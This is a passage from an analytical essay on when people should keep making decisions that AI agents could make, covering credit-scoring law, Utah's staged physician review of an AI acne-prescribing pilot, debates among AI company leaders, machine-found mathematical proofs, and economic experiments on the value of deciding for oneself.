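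In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and SCHUFA had much of the real authority. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants could itself be making the decision if employers nearly always follow the ranking. The judgment doesn't specify how much a bank employee must do for the bank to stop drawing strongly on a score. It would probably be enough for the employee to read payslips and often depart from the score, but not just to confirm refusals.

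The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the proposal, describes the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A rule can also require less human involvement as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health start a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate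 acne and excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, as Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports.

Normally, only a licensed clinician can prescribe these drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that a 2024 law lets the state agree not to enforce certain rules against a company while the company tests an AI service. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry to grant this relief. Utah thus replaced the requirement that a clinician prescribe with another requirement for a person, which loosens in stages.

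| Patients | Physician's review | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out | Stop a bad prescription |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after it goes out | Correct a treatment that has begun |
| All later patients | A sample | Reveal a pattern of errors |

For the last stage, HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, while *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a weekly sample.

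Reviewing the first 500 patients can reveal a common error but not a rare one. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100, the state could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%. If they found none among all 500, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. If the app makes one serious error in every 200 prescriptions and writes 1,000 a month, a physician who reads 100 of them each month has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error in a given month. The chance rises to about 95% over six months, but by then about 30 patients would have received the wrong treatment.

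Those odds are tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but they wouldn't be for heart drugs. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, mentioned high prices, long waits and a shortage of health workers. If physicians had to approve every prescription forever, much of the saving would disappear.

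The decision to loosen oversight should depend on results as well as the number of patients, because reaching a certain number doesn't prove that the app is safe. Nolla has to report harmful side effects within 24 hours and disclose how often the reviewing physicians agree with the AI. A high agreement rate would be reassuring only if the physicians judged each case before seeing the AI's choice, since otherwise they might just accept it. In two other health pilots that Utah approved at the same time, the companies need regulators' written permission before reducing human oversight.

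Doctors also wanted a say in the rules. Earlier in 2026, Utah had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a protest letter, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). HealthDay reports that the board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned of risks to patients, and that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs. Nolla met the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews. Doctors understand the risks better than most people, but they also have a financial interest in who may prescribe.

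### Why legislators require a person

Safety is the most common reason for these rules. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the AI Act, connects oversight with preventing irreversible harm and reducing biased results. The safety argument depends on *g*, so it is weaker if reviewers catch few errors or the system makes very few.

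Legislators may also want someone to answer for harm. A patient hurt by a prescription may want compensation, an explanation and an assurance that somebody will prevent a repeat. Software can't pay damages or lose a licence, but a company can, so the law can provide much of this accountability without requiring a person to approve each decision. A named individual adds personal knowledge of the case and a professional reputation to protect, but only if they examined the case.

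Dignity is a reason to require a person even if the software is more accurate. SCHUFA calculated its scores by assigning each applicant to a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that they would behave alike. An applicant may object to this and want someone at the bank to consider their own circumstances. People also often accept an unwelcome decision more readily when somebody has listened to them. This value resembles *v*, the value of taking part, but it belongs to the applicant, who wants a say. A human clerk who refuses everyone from a certain postcode shows no more respect than the software, so this reason supports requiring a real hearing, not just a human signature.

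Legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind other people, matters most when governments use their power. A judge can send someone to prison because the law gives judges that authority, which a bystander lacks even if they know more about the case. Citizens can vote out a government whose tax rules they dislike. They would lose that power if officials had to follow rules that an AI system had written and nobody could change, even if the rules were good.

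### Meaningful human control

Each of these reasons requires more than a person's presence. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define what else is needed. Campaigners and governments were already demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons but hadn't agreed on what it meant. The paper draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people have the control that responsibility requires if their actions come from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A person acting under hypnosis doesn't meet this test.

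Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. If a travel company believes a child flying alone shouldn't spend a night at an airport, its rebooking agent should detect when a passenger is such a child and choose a flight that avoids an overnight wait. An agent that ignores the child's age fails this condition, even if a clerk approves every booking.

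Tracing means being able to connect the outcome to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. A clerk who approves bookings without knowing how the agent fails doesn't meet this condition, but a manager who tested the agent and chose its limits might.

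Under this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody watches it, and approving every step doesn't guarantee such control. The account therefore supports careful design and informed managers more than constant approval. But it is hard to turn into a legal test, because the airline, the passenger and the agent's developer may have different reasons, and the definition alone doesn't determine whose should count. It is also hard to show that an agent will respond to reasons in situations that nobody has tested.

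### Objections to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that people mostly lack. Officials find it hard to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and being able to overrule it doesn't help if they do so in the wrong cases.

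Green's larger concern is that such rules make harmful systems easier to adopt. A government agency that would struggle to justify an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision. The official's presence reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, attention shifts from the people who bought or built the system to the person operating it. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

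*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it was shut, yet they received much of the blame.

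Utah's pilot could create a similar problem. Nolla's chief executive has said that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. In the last stage, a prescription may harm a patient without the clinician ever having seen it. If a court or the press treated the name as proof that the clinician controlled the prescription, the clinician would take the blame for a choice the software made under limits agreed by the company and the state. Liability is more likely to prevent harm if it falls on those who can change the software, its limits or the amount of checking.

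### Replies to the objections

Supporters of oversight rules can accept the evidence that people review badly and ask for better conditions for reviewers. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, which many of the reviewers in experiments lacked. But a company could formally comply and still have an overseer who misses most errors, so Green's demand for evidence applies to well-resourced oversight too.

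The right to contest a decision is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to stay alert through hundreds of routine cases. The applicant says which decision may be wrong and why, and the reviewer examines that one. Green's findings about routine oversight are therefore weaker evidence against this part of Article 22. However, a reviewer can still defer to the software, and many people never contest a decision.

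Requiring a person can also be a reasonable temporary measure while a regulator collects evidence. In Utah, physicians see every prescription for the first 500 patients, which protects those patients and shows how the app performs. This works only if the regulator is willing to tighten the rules after bad results as well as loosen them after good ones.

Elish's argument is a reason for lawmakers to separate the duty to review from liability for harm. They could require a clinician's review and still make the company pay for harm that a careful reviewer couldn't have prevented. The company would then have a reason to improve the software, and it couldn't save money by giving the clinician too little time. The clinician would remain responsible for ignoring an obvious danger.

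### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep making decisions that an AI system would make better. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people an AI cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

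Three days after Wang's post, the news site Axios reported that such remarks were aimed at Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument is that people should drive less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that the same could apply to other decisions if AI prevents more deaths. Mills based this account on people familiar with internal discussions, and also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said that "life-critical" and "safety-critical" cases were ones "we really want to turn over" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even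 if they made worse decisions.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, which distinguishes tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, from governing. Amodei thinks AI should do many of these tasks alone, but he would limit some uses because of job losses or because AI might build its successors faster than people can control. Advocates of autocracy have long claimed that it decides faster or better than democracy, and Amodei argues that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if that were true. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI.

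Altman and Amodei appear to agree about governing. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as Anthropic's do. All three companies compete for the same customers, and each has reason to appear the most trustworthy, so their statements are weak evidence of how much control their products leave to people. Axios stood by its report. In his post, Amodei disputed Axios's use of a remark about autonomous weapons but didn't mention the one about life-critical cases.

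AI is most clearly doing a task rather than governing when a person sets the goal, bears most of the consequences and can stop using it. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and can get out. People can't escape a government's laws so easily, so they need a way to change them. Credit scoring falls in between. For a single bank, the software completes a task, but if every bank uses the same software, its criteria determine who can borrow in the whole country, even though no bank decided to let AI govern.

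Keeping people formally in charge of government may not prevent this. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science because the systems that run these fields have become too complicated. A parliament that approved an AI-written budget it couldn't evaluate would have only formal authority over the budget.

Amodei also wrote that people may prefer to keep doing some tasks themselves even if AI does them better, a reason unrelated to safety or legitimacy. The post leaves such choices partly to individuals as consumers. That works for acne treatment, since a patient who dislikes the app can still visit a dermatologist, but not for a lending rule that every bank follows, because no customer can opt out of it alone.

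## Activities done for the person's own understanding or accomplishment

Some tasks people keep for themselves have a purpose that an agent can't fulfil, however good its work is. For example, a teacher sets an essay on the French Revolution so that students will learn about it, and a student who hands in an essay written by an agent has learned little or nothing.

Suppose a traveller bound for Mexico can either let an agent translate or take Spanish lessons that cost $300 in fees and time. If the traveller only wants to order dinner, the lessons add nothing to the result and waste $300. If the traveller wants to speak Spanish and values that at $500, the lessons are worth taking even if the agent translates perfectly. The $500 can count as *g*, if the result is defined as a traveller who speaks Spanish, or as *v*, if the result is defined as dinner, but not as both.

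Involvement in these activities is both required and desired. The traveller who wants to learn Spanish has to take part, because nobody can learn it for them. But the goal exists only because the traveller holds it, so one who stops caring about Spanish can drop the lessons and lose nothing. By contrast, a hotel booked in the wrong Naples is a bad result whether or not anyone wanted to help book it.

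### A proof that nobody understood

Mathematics recently had a public example of an output produced without fulfilling its purpose. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the subject's best-known open problem until 20 November 2026. That day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean confirmed the proof a day later.

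At that point the proof was certain, but nobody could explain it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that a description of them based on a machine-written summary "might make zero sense".

Whether this mattered depended on what a person wanted from the proof. Large parts of number theory assume a generalised version of the hypothesis, which the same code also proves. Anyone who relies on those results could stop worrying about the assumption without reading any of the code. Someone who had always wondered why the primes behave as they do still had no explanation.

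People still had to supervise in the ordinary way, because Lean can't establish that the statement it has checked is the famous one. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes how the reviewers first confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched a definition that experts had reviewed. That check belongs to *g* in the usual sense, and it requires far less than understanding the proof.

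### The Fields medallists' declaration

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, argued that AI companies were pursuing the wrong goal. One of them, Tao, published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on his blog. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

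The argument is roughly as follows. Mathematicians want to understand the structure of shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. They can't measure understanding directly, so they have used famous problems to mark progress. A solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, often for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI can now supply a solution without the new ideas or the work of making them understandable. If companies and universities keep counting solutions, they will reward something that no longer shows whether anyone understands more.

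Proving a theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that for most of history, people could not prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. They conclude that mathematicians may need a new ideal of proof, in which people can understand a proof and share it. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever one calls the code. Their more substantial point is that a reader can, in principle, check an intelligible proof without trusting anybody, but has to trust the checker for 17 million lines of code.

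The medallists also claim that the rush to solve problems does harm. Hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. Supervisors give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills, and ideas that no mathematician takes up and teaches never become part of the subject. The declaration says AI could speed up genuine study, and doesn't oppose AI itself.

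Some mathematicians stressed the importance of understanding before machines began to beat them at proving theorems. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) opens with a passage from 1994 in which the Fields medallist William Thurston denied that mathematicians have a production quota of theorems and measured success by whether people come to think more clearly.

Not every mathematician shares the medallists' order of priorities. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. When an AI solves a problem first, mathematicians who wanted to understand it can still study the answer, but those who wanted to be the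 one to solve it have lost the chance for good.

### Learning from machine-made proofs

The most persuasive reply to the declaration is that people can learn from a proof whether a person or a machine found it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, which predates modern AI, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a machine's proof, and Nguyen thinks the effort could make them decide what is worth understanding.

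Events since then mostly support Nguyen. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had condensed the argument to half a page. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof combined many things people had "toyed with" but had never put together. Mathematicians analyzed the AI's proof and learned that these ideas could be combined.

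The full Riemann proof has been harder to understand. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a readable version of about 300,000 lines and another of about 76,000, less than half of one per cent of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had used three companies' AI tools to help write a 265-page account of the ideas, though several intermediate results still had to be proved in a form that researchers can readily follow. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, gives a short derivation but leaves one necessary bound unproved. After 12 days, mathematicians understood much of the argument but not all of it, and AI had helped them at nearly every stage.

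These examples are counterexamples to the claim that machine-made proofs are useless for understanding. They also show that people have to be involved, since nobody learned anything from the shorter code until someone studied it. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a machine that answers the most pressing questions, writes beautiful explanations and poses good new problems. Even that machine "would not, in itself, produce human understanding", so Litt expects human mathematicians to be needed more than ever, provided that people value understanding.

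AI changes the kind of work that understanding requires. Mathematicians used to have to discover a proof before anyone could understand it, and now they may only have to study one. But a person who spends years on a problem also learns which approaches fail and why. Superinteressante reports that Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. A finished proof by an AI may contain none of it, although a developer could presumably have the AI record its failed attempts.

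Experts' attention is also scarce. The Riemann hypothesis drew experts from all over the world within hours, but most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release are unlikely to get the same attention. If universities mainly reward new theorems, a young mathematician has little reason to spend a year explaining somebody else's, let alone a machine's. M. Levent Doğan, the second respondent in Proofs and Prompts, blames the profession for this. Departments have counted papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. Litt similarly fears that badly designed institutions could let human understanding stall even while AI is far better than people at mathematics.

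### What an old problem can still teach

The declaration's worry about students is weaker than it looks, and Gowers's own story shows why. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any whole number *n* above 2, two *n*th powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another *n*th power. For *n* = 3, this means that the difference between two cubes is never a cube. Gowers wrote out the cubes, took the differences between neighbours, then took the differences of those:

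| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

Gowers found by experiment that repeatedly taking the differences between consecutive *n*th powers always leads to a constant row, whose value is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so 6 for cubes and 24 for fourth powers). This didn't prove the theorem, but when the subject came up in lessons years later, Gowers understood it much better than if a teacher had introduced it.

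Gowers tells this as an example of what the medallists got right, that people learn from thinking about a problem even if they fail to solve it. Euler had proved the case *n* = 3 more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers hadn't seen the answer, so the problem taught Gowers just as much as an unsolved one would have. By the same reasoning, a student who works on a solved problem without looking up the solution loses nothing because of the Riemann proof, though some people who keep working in the hope of being first may lose that hope. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, makes a similar distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), arguing for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, and against preserving unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working.

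### Doing the exercise and learning from it

Schools and universities assign work whose results nobody needs for their own sake. If a teacher receives 30 correct answers to the same equation, they are useful only as evidence of what the students know. Answers written by an AI don't provide that evidence.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how practising with AI affects pupils' later performance without it. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part. After the teacher had gone over a topic, some classes practised with their notes and textbook, some could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints designed with teachers and avoided giving away answers. All of the pupils then took an exam without AI.

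Pupils with the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. A school that looked only at the practice scores would therefore have concluded that the ordinary assistant helped. The pupils who used it also didn't think they had learned less.

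The experiment took place at one school, used a 2023 model that often got the problems wrong, and tested students soon after they practiced. It can't show how a year with a current AI tutor would affect them. In Anthropic's experiment with junior programmers, those who had AI help also scored lower on a later quiz.

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports on a Stanford review, published in November, that went through 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This fits the idea that learners have to do the thinking, but it doesn't mean they have to do everything. A statistics student, for example, can let software do the arithmetic without learning less, unless the course is meant to teach arithmetic.

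In learning, the person who makes the effort is also not always the one who wants the result. A medical school wants its students to know anatomy, partly because they may one day have to supervise AI that reads scans, but a tired student may want only to pass. For that student, having an agent do the coursework saves effort and loses nothing. The school therefore can't rely on the student's own wishes and has to require their involvement by testing without AI.

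### Having made it oneself

Accomplishment is a different purpose from understanding. Someone who understands a novel perfectly may still want to have written one themselves. If an agent writes it for them, they do not get that accomplishment, even if every sentence is better than they could have written.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which an AI wrote some or all of a text on the participant's behalf. Participants mostly didn't feel that an AI-generated text was theirs, though they tended not to credit the AI in public. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt they owned it. Tailoring the AI's text to the participant didn't increase this feeling, so it seems to depend on contributing to the text rather than on how closely the text resembles the participant's own writing.

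Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked people to write either a short story or instructions for an AI to write one. Longer instructions made people feel more ownership, apparently because they had thought more about the plot, but the gain levelled off as the instructions approached the length of the story. Both papers rely on people's reports about texts that mattered little to them. People might feel more strongly about a dissertation or a wedding speech, and would probably feel nothing about a routine business email.

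People will also pay more for something they helped make. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some participants assemble a plain storage box and others inspect a pre-assembled one. With real money at stake, the builders bid an average of 78 cents for the box and the others 48 cents. In another experiment, people who finished building a box bid $1.46, while those the experimenters stopped halfway bid 59 cents. Evidently, effort raised people's bids only when they finished the box.

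Some of the extra 30 cents may reflect a mistake about quality rather than *v*. When participants folded paper animals, they valued their own clumsy ones almost as highly as other people valued an expert's, and they expected others to agree, so they were paying partly for quality the animals didn't have. The objects were also cheap, the tasks were brief, and no AI was involved, so the amounts are weak evidence of what a lawyer or an engineer would give up to keep a part in the work.

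The evidence on professionals is poor. The most widely quoted figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), which reported that 82% of scientists at a materials company were less satisfied with their work after it adopted AI. MIT has since said it has no confidence in the paper's data. More reliable evidence comes from four online experiments with 3,562 participants by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025). People who did one task with AI and then another alone reported less interest and more boredom in the second. The experiments concern motivation more than accomplishment, and the tasks were short exercises.

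Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without insight into how people do it, and Gowers writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared. Gowers still thinks it is worth understanding how people find proofs.

### Enjoyment, and mistaken beliefs about what one must do

A task that a person does merely for enjoyment can look the same from outside as one done for understanding. An essay in Boston Review suggests that mathematicians themselves blur the distinction, often saying they seek "understanding" because it sounds more respectable than playing for a living.

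One way to tell whether someone does an activity for enjoyment, understanding or accomplishment is to ask what could replace it. Someone who does number theory on Sunday afternoons for fun would lose little by switching to an equally absorbing hobby. Someone who wants to know why the primes are distributed as they are would gladly accept a clear explanation from a machine, but not a game of chess. Someone who wants to have proved a theorem would accept neither. Many people want all three, as Gowers probably did at 11, and an agent can take away one while leaving the others. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* similarly argued that solving open problems is only one of the aims of mathematics, and that AI doesn't change why people might want to do it.

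People can also be wrong about needing to do a task themselves. A researcher may insist on drafting every literature summary because they are sure an agent would miss something. That is a belief about *g*, and the researcher should give it up if the agent turns out to miss less. The belief that one has to do the work to learn is harder to correct, because it is often true and because people, like the Turkish pupils, judge their own learning badly. A researcher who thinks that writing the summaries is the only way to absorb the field could test this by writing half of them, reading the agent's version of the rest, and checking a month later which papers they can still explain.

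## Wanting a say for its own sake

Some people want to make a choice even when they would learn nothing from it and an agent would choose equally well. Economists have run experiments with real money that separate the value people place on making a choice from the value they place on the outcome.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

The power to make a given choice, which economists call a decision right, can be valuable in two ways. Its instrumental value is the better outcome it lets a person reach, which belongs to *g*, the gain in the result. Its intrinsic value is whatever the right is worth beyond that, and belongs to *v*, the value of taking part. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the intrinsic part by first finding the point at which a person doesn't mind whether they keep a decision or give it away. At that point,

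value of the outcome if they keep it + intrinsic value of the right = value of the outcome if they give it away.

Suppose someone at this point would value the outcome of keeping the decision at 60 and the outcome of giving it away at 70 if each were just a lottery ticket. The right to decide must then be worth 10 to them, because they would accept an outcome worth 10 less to keep it.

The experiment took place in Zurich, mostly with students. It paired two people, a "principal", who started with the right to run a project, and an "agent", who could take it over. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. They also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of success. More effort cost more, and only the person running the project paid.

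In one of the ten games, a failed project paid the principal 100 points. A success paid 220 in the principal's preferred version and 190 in the agent's. The cost of effort was its square divided by 100. A principal who cared only about average earnings would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points and gives a 60% chance of success, and would expect 100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36 = 136 points. If the agent ran the project with an effort of 40, the principal would also expect 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 136 points. This principal should give the project to any agent who chose an effort above 40.

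Each principal stated the lowest effort at which they would hand over the project, without knowing what effort the agent had chosen. They handed it over only if the agent's effort reached that minimum. A principal who set the minimum too low could give up a project they would rather have kept, and setting it too high could do the reverse. Their best choice was therefore to state the effort at which they were indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over, whatever they expected of the agent, so distrust shouldn't have affected their answers.

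Suppose a principal in this game demands an effort of 60. Handing over the project at that effort would earn the principal 154 points on average, 18 more than keeping it. The principal seems to want the extra 18 points in return for giving up control, but a dislike of risk or concern for what the agent earns could also explain the demand.

To rule out these explanations, Bartling and colleagues later showed the same people 20 lotteries and asked for the smallest certain sum they would accept instead of each. The principals didn't know that each person's lotteries were based on their own earlier choices. For every game, a "control lottery" had the payoffs and odds of keeping the project, and a "delegation lottery" had those of handing it over at exactly the minimum effort. The lotteries appeared in random order, with no mention of projects or of handing over a decision. Each lottery also paid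 another participant, as the project had, so a principal's attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings should have affected both parts of the experiment in the same way.

The principals had a reason to answer honestly. A computer drew a sum at random, and they received the drawn sum if it was at least as large as the one they had named. Otherwise they played the lottery. Naming more or less than the lottery was worth to them could therefore leave them with the option they liked less.

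If people placed no intrinsic value on the right to decide, they should have valued the two lotteries in each pair equally. The 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average. Averaged over the ten games, 83% of them put a positive value on the right to decide. The lotteries' average earnings differed by less, 7.1%. The valuations probably differed by more because keeping the project was usually riskier.

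Bartling and colleagues also tested several other explanations. Principals started with the right to decide, so giving it up might have felt like a loss, but those who disliked losses more in a separate test didn't value the right more. Most also didn't seem to think they could influence luck, since 91% wouldn't pay anything to roll the dice themselves. Confusion is harder to rule out because the game was so complicated, but principals could revise their choices after seeing what each would lead to, and their minimums changed with the payoffs roughly as they should have. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment and found no significant difference from the original results for people deciding alone.

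Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of the right. If the value kept rising in proportion to the stakes, people would give up a lot of money to keep a say in buying a house. But participants earned about 75 Swiss francs each, so the experiment can't show whether this holds for larger sums.

People also valued the right to decide more when the two sides' interests were closer. In two of the games, both versions of the project paid the same, so the two sides had no conflict over which to choose, but principals still wanted to keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't account for this, because in it the right matters only for its effect on the outcome. If an AI agent shared its user's aims, the user could therefore have one less reason to keep a decision and still want to make it.

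Bartling and colleagues suggest that a decision is less pleasant when it goes against somebody else's interests. This may not apply to an AI agent, because a traveller who overrules an agent's choice of hotel doesn't harm the agent's interests.

### Who pays for the preference

A person who gives up their own money for the satisfaction of deciding isn't necessarily making a mistake, but it is different when a manager uses an employer's money. Bartling and colleagues mention the failed merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham in 1998. The top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what in the new company, and the firms merged only two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. We can't tell from this one anecdote what the executives wanted, but a manager who refuses to use a better-performing AI agent could impose a similar cost on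 shareholders.

The same preference can save an employer money. Some studies find that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings for more freedom in their work. If so, a company that gives an agent all the interesting decisions may have to pay its remaining staff more. But pay data can't isolate how much people value making decisions, because they may also take such jobs for the flexible hours or because they expect to earn more later.

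### Betting on oneself

Overconfidence can look like a wish for control. Someone who refuses to let an agent choose their investments may enjoy choosing them, or wrongly think they choose better than the agent. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, separated the two by asking people what they believed before offering them a choice.

Owens and colleagues describe the design in a 2012 version of the paper. Participants looked at each logic question in a quiz for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they would answer it correctly. They did the same for questions that an anonymous partner would answer, estimating the partner's chance. Then they chose one bet from each of several pairs. One bet paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed them their own estimates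 as they chose.

Suppose a participant gives themselves a 60% chance and their partner 65%. By their own estimates, the bet on themselves is worth $12 and the bet on their partner $13. If they bet on themselves, they give up $1, or about 8% of what they could expect to earn. Economists use the term "control premium" for the expected earnings a person gives up to decide for themselves.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, compared with the 56.4% expected if they had followed their own estimates. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

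The 56.4% already accounts for overconfidence because it is based on the participants' own estimates, even if those were inflated. In the 2012 version, whose figures differ somewhat, participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices. People with accurate beliefs who wanted only to earn the most would have done so in 50%. Owens and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of that gap to overconfidence and a third to the wish for control.

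People may also avoid betting on a partner because they know less about the partner's ability than their own, so the odds are less clear. To test this, some participants were shown their partner's own estimate, and others were also shown the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had got the question right. This information hardly changed the control premium.

A minority of participants accounted for much of the average premium. The most common premium was zero, and only a little more than a quarter of them had a clearly positive one. A company could reduce overconfidence by showing people how often they and the agent had been right, but this wouldn't change the mind of someone who already knew the odds and wanted to decide anyway.

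### Power, independence and self-reliance

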